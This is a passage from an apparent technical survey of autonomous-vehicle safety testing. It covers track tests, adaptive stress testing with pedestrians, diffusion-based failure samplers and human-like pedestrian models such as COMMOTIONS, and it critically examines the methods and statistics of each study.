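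At the University of Michigan's Mcity track, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. The car passed all ten tests, five with a dummy car turning left across its path and five with a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk. In simulation, Autoware had hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases without a crosswalk, but Autoware is a different driving stack, so the two results can't be compared. Five passes are also weak evidence, because a car that hits the child once in every ten tests would still pass five in a row 59% of the time.

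Developers without a track can run cheaper checks. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in three simulators and treats a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all of them. This should remove many false alarms, but it can't find a failure that all three simulators miss. Developers can also search labelled recordings of real traffic for scenes that match a Scenic program. These scenes provide real sensor data for testing perception, but the road users in them can't react when the driving stack brakes.

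### Why a second dummy is harder than the first

The Mcity team mounted its dummies on robotic platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The car and the platform both carried precise satellite positioning. Because the testers could not control the Tesla's speed, the platform adjusted its movement to the car's so that the test began with the intended distance and speed.

With several dummies, the platforms must stay synchronised with the car and with each other, without getting in each other's way. If each platform is independently on time in 90% of runs, four are all on time in 66% of runs and ten in only 35%. The crew must repeat the other runs or accept that they no longer match the simulation. If the car brakes for the first pedestrian, it reaches the second later than planned, and a dummy on a fixed schedule may already have crossed.

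For tests with many road users, the Mcity team therefore replaced the dummies with virtual vehicles. A real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove alone on the track, while a simulator supplied surrounding traffic that reacted to the car. Earlier track tests of dense reinforcement learning also combined a real car with virtual traffic. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2026) similarly combines small mobile robots with virtual road users, to reach numbers that would be impractical with robots alone.

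The MKZ had several kinds of crash over multiple laps. The Mcity team calls this consistent with its simulations but gives no crash rate for the track. The team also bypassed the car's perception and gave Autoware the exact position of every virtual vehicle. This kind of test can check planning and vehicle dynamics in heavy traffic. However, exact positions eliminated the failures on the hard course in the small-car experiment, so the test leaves out the perception errors that mattered most there. The Mcity system can instead insert the virtual vehicles into the car's camera images, which would test perception too.

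## Searching for the most likely collision with one or two pedestrians

The pedestrian in the GoMentum tests followed a script with a few adjustable values. Adaptive stress testing instead picks the pedestrian's acceleration at every time step to look for the most likely collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft.

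*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), first presented in 2018, adapted the method to road traffic. The ego vehicle approaches a crosswalk at about 11 metres per second on a two-lane street with no other traffic. One pedestrian starts 2 metres from the middle of the ego vehicle's lane in the first scenario and 4 metres from it in the second. The third scenario repeats the first but adds a second pedestrian 5 metres away on the far side. Every pedestrian starts out walking across the street at 1.4 metres per second.

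For each pedestrian, the search picks six numbers per time step. Two are the pedestrian's accelerations along and across the road, and the other four are errors in the ego vehicle's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity in those directions. The search can therefore cause a collision by moving the pedestrian, distorting the ego vehicle's measurements, or both. A run of 100 steps has 600 numbers for one pedestrian and 1,200 for two. Even if each number could take only five values, the count of possible runs with one pedestrian would have 420 digits.

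### How the reward ranks collisions

The most likely failure is the run that has the largest value of

p(a₁) × p(a₂) × … × p(a_T)

among all runs that end in a collision. Here *a_t* stands for the numbers picked at step *t*, and *p* is their probability under the base distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a program that earns log *p(a_t)* at each step and maximises its total finds the same run. Reinforcement learning is designed to maximise such totals.

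Koren and colleagues use a slightly different reward:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle hits a pedestrian | 0 |
| The time runs out without a collision | −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance in metres from the ego vehicle to the closest pedestrian |
| Any other time step | −log(1 + M) |

The large penalty makes even a very improbable collision score higher than a miss. A run that ends with the pedestrian 3 metres away loses 13,000 points, while the best collisions in the experiment lost between 1.7 and 161. The distance term helps early in the search, when few runs end in a collision, because it rewards pedestrians for ending up closer to the car.

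*M* is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of numbers is compared with their normal spread. The base distribution here is a bell curve around zero for each number, so on average the pedestrian holds course and the sensors are correct. For one pedestrian,

M = √(a₁²/v₁ + a₂²/v₂ + … + a₆²/v₆),

where each *v* is the variance of that number. The variance is 0.1 for acceleration in the walking direction and 0.01 for sideways acceleration. With perfect sensors, speeding up by 0.3 metres per second squared gives *M* = √(0.09/0.1) = 0.95. The same acceleration sideways gives *M* = √(0.09/0.01) = 3, so the search pays more for a swerve than for a change of pace.

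This reward can rank runs differently from their actual probabilities. A pedestrian might change speed with one hard push, at *M* = 4, or with four gentle pushes at *M* = 1. The reward subtracts log 5 = 1.6 for the hard push and 4 × log 2 = 2.8 for the gentle ones, so the hard push scores higher. But under a bell curve, the logarithm of the probability falls by *M*²/2 for each push, a total of 8 for the hard push and 2 for the gentle ones. The gentle version is therefore about 400 times as likely (e⁶). In the results below, "most likely" means according to the reward, which is only a rough substitute for the base distribution.

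### Tree search and reinforcement learning

Koren and colleagues compared two ways of maximising the reward. One, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible runs, with a branch for each choice it has tried. Each choice is a seed, a number that initialises the simulator's random number generator. The simulator then draws the accelerations and sensor errors from the base distribution. The same seed always produces the same draw, so a list of seeds reproduces a whole run. Lee and colleagues designed the search this way because they received ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. To return to an earlier moment, they restarted the simulator and replayed the seeds.

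At each point in the tree, the program either draws a new seed or reuses the known seed *x* with the highest value of

Q(x) + c √(log N / N(x)).

*Q(x)* is the average reward that followed when the program chose seed *x*. *N* counts its visits to this point in the tree, *N(x)* counts how often it chose *x* there, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for seeds that the program has rarely tried. The program also limits how many seeds it tries at each point. This limit grows slowly with the number of visits, for example to ten seeds after 100 visits. Without it, the program would keep drawing new seeds and learn very little about any of them. Once a run leaves the known part of the tree, the program completes it with random seeds.

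The reinforcement learning method trains a neural network that receives the position and velocity of each pedestrian relative to the ego vehicle, and outputs the centre of a bell curve for every acceleration and sensor error. The simulator draws values from these curves, and training shifts the curves towards values that led to higher rewards. What the network learns about a pedestrian 2 metres away also helps with one 2.1 metres away. Tree search can't generalise like this, because neighbouring seeds, such as 41 and 42, produce unrelated movements.

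The network also has the advantage of being given the pedestrians' positions, which tree search is not. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removes this advantage by using a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next and does not need the simulator's internal state. The recurrent network also covers a continuous range of starting conditions, whereas the earlier network had to be retrained for each one.

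### Results with one and two pedestrians

Both methods found collisions in all three scenarios. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | 491 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
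| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Reinforcement learning needed 0.16% as many steps as tree search in the first scenario, 43% in the second and 0.06% in the third. Koren and colleagues say it needed less than 1%, which is not true of the second scenario.

The tree-search figures are also inflated. Koren and colleagues ran 100 separate searches, averaged the number of steps each needed to find a collision, and multiplied the average by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. They don't describe doing this for reinforcement learning. A single tree search took an average of 4.9 million steps in the first scenario, 18,500 in the second and 16.1 million in the third. Compared with a single search, reinforcement learning needed a sixth as many steps in the first scenario and a sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the second.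 This comparison is still not quite fair, because the tree-search count stops at a collision, while the network kept training until it had converged on a likely one.

Reinforcement learning found collisions with higher rewards than tree search did. Part of the difference comes from sensor noise, which tree search could not reduce to zero because it draws every value at random. Small errors add up under this reward, so a run of 100 random steps with one pedestrian would score about −119 even if nothing unusual happened. Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree-search rewards without the noise. This raised them to −71, −15 and −104, still lower than the reinforcement-learning rewards in every scenario.

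### Why one seed for two pedestrians is a problem

With two pedestrians, a single seed determines all 12 numbers in a time step. If a seed makes the second pedestrian step towards the car at the right moment but also makes the first one lurch sideways, tree search cannot keep the useful movement and change only the other, because a new seed changes both. In the third scenario, the ego vehicle hit the second pedestrian, but tree search also made the first one accelerate hard towards the far side of the road, which made the run less likely.

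The number of random draws a search needs grows quickly with the number of road users. Suppose one in ten random movements is suitable for each pedestrian at a given moment. A search that could choose and evaluate each movement separately would need about ten draws per pedestrian, or 20 for two and 40 for four. With a shared seed, all the movements must be suitable in the same draw, which takes about 100 draws for two pedestrians and 10,000 for four. Giving each pedestrian a separate seed would let the search change one movement at a time, but a single reward for the whole run still wouldn't show whose movement helped.

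The neural network has separate outputs for each pedestrian, so it can leave one alone while it moves the other. In its solution to the third scenario, the first pedestrian turned slightly at the start and then walked on with very little acceleration. With the second pedestrian added, the search took only 25% more computation than in the first scenario. But the collision involved only one pedestrian, so the experiment gives little indication of how well the method would find a failure that requires precise timing from both.

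### A weak driver and careless pedestrians

Koren and colleagues tested the Intelligent Driver Model rather than a full driving stack. The model is a formula that sets a car's speed from the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. They modified it to treat the closest pedestrian on the road as a vehicle ahead. The modified model keeps the car in its lane and ignores anyone who has not yet stepped onto the road. They acknowledge that this is unsafe, but their purpose was to test the search method. In the second scenario, the pedestrian only has to keep walking to be hit, which explains the reward of −1.7. Koren and colleagues blame the vehicle for this collision and suggest that it should look beyond the kerb.

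In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian is blamed, so the collisions do not show a developer what to fix. The base distribution makes this problem worse because it does not depend on whether a car is coming. Real pedestrians usually look, and they differ in how they respond. The distribution also treats each time step as independent, so if someone makes a single decision to turn back halfway across, the model counts every step of the turn as a separate coincidence.

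Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward to find more useful collisions. CARS checks responsibility after a run, but they made it part of the search reward, using the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules. A collision earns the top reward only if the ego vehicle broke the rules in more than a set share of the time steps. If the run ends without such a collision, the penalty depends on that share instead of the distance to the pedestrian.

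The test used one pedestrian and 1,000 runs from each trained search program. With the original reward, the ego vehicle was not at fault in most of the collisions. In one, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the new reward, the ego vehicle broke the rules at some point in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one case, sensor noise kept it from stopping at all for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

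A second change rewards collisions that differ from earlier ones. The program divides each path into the same number of segments, finds the average position in each and measures the distance between matching positions. If two paths are 1, 2 and 3 metres apart in their three segments, their dissimilarity is the average, 2 metres. Corso and colleagues tried this with one car following another towards a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. They counted a failure if the cars came too close to each other or the lead car came too close to a pedestrian.

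| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for dissimilar paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the lead car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, the search found the same kind of failure 25 times: the lead car stops well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian approaches it. With the new reward, the search found two faults in the driving, but pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures. Combining the new reward with the responsibility rules might have removed many of those 15, but the two changes were tested separately.

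*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) generalises the reward into a template with a large penalty for runs without a failure, a penalty for improbable actions and optional terms that guide the search. Koren and colleagues recommend making the penalty for improbable actions proportional to the logarithm of their probability. This would fix the problem with hard pushes, but their crosswalk example uses the Mahalanobis distance, which penalises one hard push the same as four gentle ones.

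They argue that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. This holds only if the search finds the true maximum, and they acknowledge that the search can get stuck at a local maximum and needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. The bound applies to each failure separately, not to the overall failure rate.

### Slower simulators and more vehicles

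A million simulator steps are practical only if each step is fast. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) connected the method to DriveSim, a detailed simulator from NVIDIA, where 4,060 steps took 10 hours. At that speed, the million steps for two pedestrians would take more than 100 days, and the 1.61 billion for tree search would take about 450 years.

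They therefore find a collision in a simple simulator first and then adapt it to the detailed one. The second search starts ten steps before the end of the known collision, where causing a crash is easy. Whenever it succeeds, it moves the starting point back four steps, until it can cause the collision from the beginning. If it fails at five starting points in a row, it rejects the collision as an artefact of the simple simulator. In a test where only the detailed simulator modelled the car's laser scanner, this reduced the number of steps in the detailed simulator from 135,000 to 6,330, plus 100,000 steps in the simple one.

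The DriveSim test still used one pedestrian and the modified Intelligent Driver Model. Koren and colleagues also warn that starting from simple collisions can steer the search away from failures that occur only in the detailed simulator. They accept this because their goal is to find a likely failure, not to estimate the failure rate.

Adding road users requires a different shortcut. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* tests a left turn among four other vehicles, each with seven possible actions per time step, such as braking or switching on an indicator. This gives 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations per step. The method lets only one vehicle deviate from its normal driving at each step, which leaves 4 × 7 = 28 options. It then combines solutions for the four pairs of vehicles, as described earlier for the Stanford AI Lab's method.

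The ego vehicle again used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, and this search caused a collision in 22% of runs, compared with 0.11% when the simulator drew actions from the base distribution. In one collision, a car signalled a turn but drove straight, and the ego vehicle pulled out in front of it. Two vehicles can still deviate at almost the same time, because a step lasts only 0.18 seconds, but the search cannot make both brake hard throughout the same second.

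### From a single likely failure to a range of failures

Researchers have more recently also tried to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model to generate many different sequences of sensor errors that lead to a collision. They run a batch of generated sequences, train the model on the 10% that came closest to a collision, and repeat. In their test, the ego vehicle crosses an intersection with one other vehicle. Each run has 23 observations with four errors each, so a sequence consists of 92 numbers.

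For comparison, errors were also drawn at random for three weeks on a computer cluster. In the hardest of four scenarios, random sampling needed 707 million runs to find 1,028 collisions. The diffusion model for this scenario trained in 16 hours on a single graphics card. The Intelligent Driver Model again controlled the ego vehicle's speed, and the search controlled only the sensor errors, not the other vehicle. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) puts a faster version of such a diffusion model inside the vehicle's planner, which can then account for possible failures while driving. At an intersection, this planner had significantly fewer failures than the Intelligent Driver Model.

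*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, helped fund the research, and three of its employees co-wrote the paper. In the test, a car cuts in front of the truck on a motorway, and the search adds errors to the car's position as the planner receives it. For a car 50 metres ahead, the distance error has a standard deviation of 2 metres under the base distribution. Warner and colleagues chose this distribution as an upper limit on the errors of a sensor that meets its specification, so it does not describe measured errors.

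With errors drawn at random, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs, so we can infer little about commercial software from the simple model's results. Adaptive stress testing nevertheless made the commercial planner crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, after training on 1,000 others. DiFS, which uses a diffusion model, caused a crash in about 3% of runs.

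Despite its higher rate, adaptive stress testing found collisions that closely resembled one another. Their average log-probability was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for DiFS. That is an enormous difference on a logarithmic scale, although longer runs also have lower totals. The search was also sensitive to its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each batch of data. In preliminary tests, it caused crashes in 96% of runs at the default learning rate but in only 3% at a rate about three times higher.

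Avoiding four of the nine DiFS collisions would have required the truck to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner, although it was acting on false positions. They also used principal component analysis to reduce 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing to a few typical error sequences. This method is closely related to the compression that de Gelder and colleagues applied to braking manoeuvres. The error sequences caused collisions again in every scenario Warner and colleagues tried, which gives developers a small set of cases to examine. The search controlled only two numbers per time step, both errors in the position of one car, and the scenarios included no pedestrians.

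## Pedestrians who differ from one another and make mistakes

Real pedestrians, unlike those in adaptive stress testing, watch the car, sometimes misjudge it, and differ in how much risk they accept. A behaviour model with these traits can produce dangerous encounters from ordinary human error. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with one pedestrian and one vehicle at a zebra crossing. The pedestrian comes from COMMOTIONS, a model assembled from existing theories of perception, decision-making and movement (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory*).

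### How the COMMOTIONS pedestrian decides to cross

The simulated pedestrian never knows exactly where the car is, because the model adds a random error to the car's position at each time step. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, turns these inexact positions into a range of plausible positions and speeds. The model then picks one position and speed from that range as the pedestrian's current belief. The same person may therefore judge a 4-second gap to be 3.6 seconds on one occasion and 4.5 on another.

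The pedestrian next compares possible actions, such as setting off, slowing down or carrying on as before. The reward at any moment is

k₁v − k₂v² − k₃a²,

where *v* is the pedestrian's speed, *a* is the acceleration and the *k*s are constants. The first term rewards progress, and the other two subtract the effort of moving and of changing speed. At a steady pace, the reward is highest at v = k₁/(2k₂), which is the preferred walking speed. For each action, the model adds up the rewards over the pedestrian's expected future, counting later rewards less. It does this once for crossing before the car and once for crossing after it.

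The result also depends on the driver. The pedestrian estimates how likely the driver is to give way, based on how the car is moving and what would suit the driver. This estimate accounts for how the driver would respond to the pedestrian's next move.

One favourable glance is not enough to start a crossing. The model keeps a running value for each action and updates it at every time step:

new value = (1 − Δt/T) × old value + (Δt/T) × latest estimate.

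Here Δt is the length of a step and *T* determines how slowly the pedestrian changes their mind. The pedestrian acts when the best action's running value exceeds that of carrying on by a set threshold. Suppose Δt is 0.1 seconds, *T* is 0.5 seconds and the threshold is 0.3. If the estimated value of setting off jumps from 0 to 0.5 and the value of waiting stays at 0, the running value of setting off rises to 0.100, 0.180, 0.244, 0.295 and then 0.336. The pedestrian sets off at the fifth step, half a second after the gap opened. Later decisions make further small changes to the walking speed.

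Perceptual error also explains why people slow down before crossing in front of a car. If a crossing takes 3.5 seconds and the car is 4 seconds away, overestimating the gap by a second barely changes the value of crossing, but underestimating it by a second makes it look as if the car will hit them. Both errors are equally common, but underestimates have the larger effect, so on balance the pedestrian is cautious. When Markkula and colleagues added the noise to the values instead of to perception, the pedestrian's speed varied at random but did not tend to fall.

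Individuals differ in parameters such as the size of the perceptual error and the decision threshold. Markkula and colleagues tried ten values for each parameter and kept the combinations that reproduced several known behaviours and avoided collisions in simulated encounters. Each remaining combination serves as one artificial person, who can still act differently each time because the perceptual errors are random.

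Two laboratory experiments support the model. In the first, 60 people in a virtual-reality room completed 7,200 trials in which they decided whether to cross between two cars. In the second, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian in linked simulators, for a total of 1,280 encounters. Markkula and colleagues did not fit the model to either experiment, although they did remove parameter combinations that left a road user standing still indefinitely. The model predicted when people set off in the first experiment and who went first in the second.

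The pedestrians in these experiments were between 19 and 36 years old, so the results provide little evidence about children or elderly people. The artificial people also do not correspond to measured individuals. A sample of 100 shows a variety of plausible behaviour, but not how common each kind is on a real street.

### The same crossing with CARLA's standard pedestrian

Wang and colleagues compared COMMOTIONS with the standard pedestrian in the CARLA simulator. According to Wang's doctoral thesis, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which includes the same study, the standard pedestrian walks towards a destination, stops if it detects a vehicle near its path, and continues when the vehicle has gone. It never judges whether a gap in traffic is long enough to cross.

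Each kind of pedestrian was tested with two vehicles. One used CARLA's built-in controller, which follows fixed rules and does not actively give way to pedestrians. The other used the full Autoware driving stack. The vehicle approached at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared 2 metres from the kerb when the vehicle was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds from the crossing (50 to 150 metres away). Each combination had 20 runs. With COMMOTIONS, these were five individuals at each arrival time, with four runs each.

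The COMMOTIONS pedestrians had no collisions with either vehicle. About 10% of them crossed first when the vehicle was 6 seconds away, and nearly all did so at 18 seconds. This agrees with studies of real pedestrians, who accept longer gaps more readily. The standard pedestrian showed no clear trend and had several collisions, mostly at 10 and 14 seconds. It caused braking harder than 2.5 metres per second squared in more than 80% of runs with the built-in controller and an arrival time of 6 seconds. With COMMOTIONS, the share stayed below 20% at every arrival time.

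The trend in gap acceptance is better evidence of realism than the lack of collisions. No collisions in 160 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 2%. CARLA can place its standard pedestrian only at preset points, so that pedestrian started at a slightly different distance from the road, which may explain some of the difference in timing.

Realistic pedestrians can also hide a vehicle's faults. The built-in controller does not give way at a zebra crossing, yet it had no collisions because the pedestrians kept out of its way. A tester who counted only collisions would rate it the same as Autoware. Tests with careful pedestrians therefore need to record near misses, hard braking and whether the vehicle or the pedestrian went first.

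### Searching for each person's riskiest moment

Wang and colleagues then sampled 100 individuals and searched for the arrival time, between 6 and 18 seconds, at which each had the smallest post-encroachment time. They used only the built-in controller, because it can run large batches of simulations automatically.

The search used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the lowest value of a function when each evaluation is slow or noisy. It starts with a few random trials and fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results. For every untried setting *x*, this model gives a predicted result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The uncertainty is small near earlier trials and larger elsewhere. A common rule is to try next the *x* with the lowest value of

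μ(x) − κσ(x),

where the constant κ controls how strongly the search favours unexplored settings.

Suppose the model predicts a post-encroachment time of 1.9 seconds, with an uncertainty of 0.2, for a vehicle 8 seconds away. For a vehicle 16 seconds away, it predicts 3.5 seconds with an uncertainty of 1.2. With κ = 2, the scores are 1.5 and 1.1, so the program tests 16 seconds next, even though the predicted result there is safer. If that run gives 4 seconds, the uncertainty around 16 seconds shrinks and the program returns to testing shorter arrival times.

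Each individual's search had 60 iterations, starting with 15 random trials. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a grid search would also have worked for a single variable. Steps of 0.2 seconds between 6 and 18 seconds would need 61 runs. They chose Bayesian optimisation because it should remain practical with more variables, but this experiment doesn't test that. The individuals were sampled at random, so the optimisation did not target riskier kinds of people.

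Eight of the 100 individuals had a post-encroachment time below 1.5 seconds, the limit that Wang and colleagues set for an unsafe encounter. These cases usually occurred when the vehicle was 6 to 10 seconds away. Some cautious, slow walkers came closest to the vehicle at arrival times above 15 seconds, because they set off late and took longer to cross. Even then, the gap was about 4 seconds.

None of the eight pedestrians behaved unsafely every time. The search kept only the lowest value for each pedestrian, so a low value may reflect one unlucky misjudgement as much as a risky person. Repeating each of the eight cases many times would show how often the near miss recurs, which a developer needs to know to judge how urgent it is.

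The closest of the 100 cases still left a gap of 1.05 seconds. According to Wang, the aim was to create risky encounters that mostly end safely, and COMMOTIONS is not meant to generate crashes. Used this way, the search can reveal poor driving, but it does not estimate how often the vehicle would hit someone.

### What it costs to prepare for an unrealistic jaywalker

In the next experiment, Wang and colleagues used the risky cases to improve the built-in controller. They changed only its braking distance, which is how close a pedestrian must be before the vehicle makes an emergency stop. Braking later saves time but increases the danger. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs 13.9 metres to stop if it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared.

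They tuned this distance three times, between 4 and 25 metres, with a different set of scenarios each time. The first set contained the eight risky COMMOTIONS cases. The second contained eight COMMOTIONS individuals with random arrival times. The third used an adversarial jaywalker from earlier research, whose rules let it dash into the road, freeze in the middle or retreat.

A braking distance was acceptable only if every scenario in the set had a post-encroachment time of at least 1.5 seconds and no deceleration above 2.5 metres per second squared. Bayesian optimisation searched for the acceptable braking distance that delayed the vehicle least, compared with the same drive without a pedestrian. Each tuned controller was then tested against the 100 COMMOTIONS individuals from the search, each at their riskiest arrival time.

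| Controller | Mean post-encroachment time | Lowest post-encroachment time | Runs with sudden braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on risky COMMOTIONS cases | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random COMMOTIONS cases | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on the jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the jaywalker made the controller too cautious. It lost five times as much time as the controller tuned on risky COMMOTIONS cases and braked suddenly more than twice as often, although both kept every gap above 1.5 seconds. The extra 0.2 seconds per encounter is small for a passenger, but sudden braking in 38% of encounters would be unpleasant and could surprise the driver behind.

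However, the 100 test cases include the eight used to tune the second controller in the table. These were the most dangerous cases before tuning, so tuning on them gave this controller an advantage in the lowest gap, which was 1.80 seconds. The controller tuned on random cases did not have this advantage, and its lowest gap was 1.23 seconds. A fair comparison would need new individuals. The overlap matters less for sudden braking, since eight cases can account for at most 8 percentage points of the fall from 83% to 17%.

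On every other measure, random COMMOTIONS cases worked slightly better than risky ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using a realistic pedestrian, with the adversarial search mainly improving the worst case. Each set contained only eight scenarios, so a different random eight might have given a different braking distance.

Wang and colleagues also do not report which braking distances the tuning selected, or whether any distance passed all eight jaywalker scenarios. If none did, every candidate would have received the same penalty, and the choice between them would have been arbitrary. They tested one pedestrian, one vehicle and one controller parameter, and present the study as a proof of concept. The study gives a plausible example of the harm that unrealistic adversaries can do, but the size of that harm in a full driving stack remains unknown.

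### Learning to cross under human limits

The formulas in COMMOTIONS describe two road users deciding who goes first. Such formulas are difficult to write by hand for busier streets. An alternative, called computational rationality, is to specify the limits of human perception and movement and let reinforcement learning find the best behaviour within them. This approach treats a human mistake as the result of a sensible decision based on poor information. Wang's thesis uses it to explain how crossing decisions depend on a vehicle's speed and arrival time, and also trains pedestrians and drivers together.

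*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team, extends the approach to roads with several lanes and steady traffic. Its simulated pedestrian notices only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away, and sees their distances with random errors. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses whether to stop, walk, run or step back, and it begins any change of movement after an average delay of 0.35 seconds.

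The pedestrian learns from a reward of 40 points for reaching the other side and a penalty of 120 for being hit. Smaller penalties discourage waiting, running, stepping back and coming within 3 metres of a vehicle. The trained pedestrian showed ten behaviours that studies of real people have documented:

- It hesitates before stepping into the road.
- It accepts shorter gaps after a long wait.
- It crosses more often when the approaching vehicle is further away in time.
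- At the same arrival time, it crosses more often in front of a faster vehicle, which is further away in distance.
- It sets off earlier when a vehicle that is giving way approaches slowly.
- It also sets off earlier when that vehicle stops further from the crossing.
- It sometimes abandons a crossing and returns to the kerb.
- It runs or steps back when in danger.
- It tends to cross all lanes in one go in light traffic.
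- It crosses lane by lane more often in heavy traffic.

This is a wider range than any of the earlier models in the comparison covers, and nobody had to program each behaviour individually. However, most of the evidence concerns the direction of an effect rather than its exact size. Running increased only slightly in denser traffic, and the trend was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

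Over 10,000 attempts, a vehicle hit the pedestrian in 7.5% of cases. CARLA's standard pedestrian had a rate of 23.3% in the same traffic. Both are far above the rate on real roads. The traffic was harsh, since the vehicles did not give way to pedestrians and the pedestrian could not see the traffic lights. The rewards may also encourage risk. If the only alternative were never to cross, and the smaller rewards are ignored, crossing would pay off whenever

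40(1 − p) − 120p > 0,

where *p* is the probability of being hit. This holds for any *p* below 25%. The pedestrian can usually wait for a better gap, so it would rarely accept such a risk, but a tester should check the penalty before treating its collisions as plausible human mistakes.

All these pedestrians follow the same learned policy. Their errors and delays vary, but unlike real people, they do not differ in age, mobility or willingness to take risks. Wang, Ebel and colleagues leave such differences to future work. They also have not tested a driving stack against these pedestrians, because CARLA's traffic program controlled all the vehicles.

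### A pedestrian who seeks out the car

Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, begins with an adversary and makes its movement less erratic. The pedestrian uses model predictive control, which repeatedly forecasts the next few moments and chooses the best sequence of moves. It minimises

w₁ × distance to the car + w₂ × time on the road + w₃ × number of changes of direction,

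with the first two terms added up over the forecast period. The first term draws the pedestrian towards the car, and the others discourage it from loitering or zigzagging.

Franco-Vivo compared this pedestrian with five other kinds, in groups of one to five, on a straight two-lane road. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. There were 500 tests for each kind and group size.

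| Kind of pedestrian | Interesting tests, one pedestrian | Interesting tests, five pedestrians | Computing time, five pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 3.8% | 22.8% | 8.2 ms |
| Starts to cross at a random moment | 5.6% | 29.8% | 7.9 ms |
| Crosses when the car is near | 11.2% | 38.6% | 10.4 ms |
| Votes with the others on who crosses | 11.2% | 34.0% | 10.9 ms |
| Uses reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 40.2% | 13.3 ms |
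| Uses model predictive control | 14.1% | 37.0% | 24.6 ms |

With one pedestrian, model predictive control produced 2.5 times as many interesting tests as crossing at a random moment, but with five it produced only 1.2 times as many. If five pedestrians had each independently produced an interesting test 14.1% of the time, 53% of tests would have been interesting, but only 37% were. Adding pedestrians mostly gave each test more chances of an intrusion, and there is no sign that five together achieved anything one could not.

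Model predictive control also had the best score for natural behaviour, but that score partly rewards finding edge cases, and the study did not compare the movements with those of real people. Franco-Vivo did not record whether the car passed the tests, so the results show how often each kind of pedestrian creates a challenge, but not how many faults each would reveal.

### What these models would need for a crowd

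None of the human-like models here represent how people in a crowd influence each other. COMMOTIONS contains only one other road user, and the pedestrian trained by Wang, Ebel and colleagues observes only vehicles, so ten copies of either at a kerb would decide independently. At an arrival time of 6 seconds, about 10% of the COMMOTIONS pedestrians crossed before the vehicle. If ten people decided independently at that rate, the chance of at least one crossing would be 65%, but the chance of five or more crossing would be about one in 600. If everyone copied the first person to go, all ten would cross in 65% of cases, and a driving stack that handles one early crosser well might fail with ten.

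Real crowds lie between these extremes. Friends may wait for each other, a parent may pull back a child, and a stranger may follow someone without looking. The voting pedestrians in Franco-Vivo's study do interact, but their rule lets only one of them cross, whereas imitation would lead others to follow.

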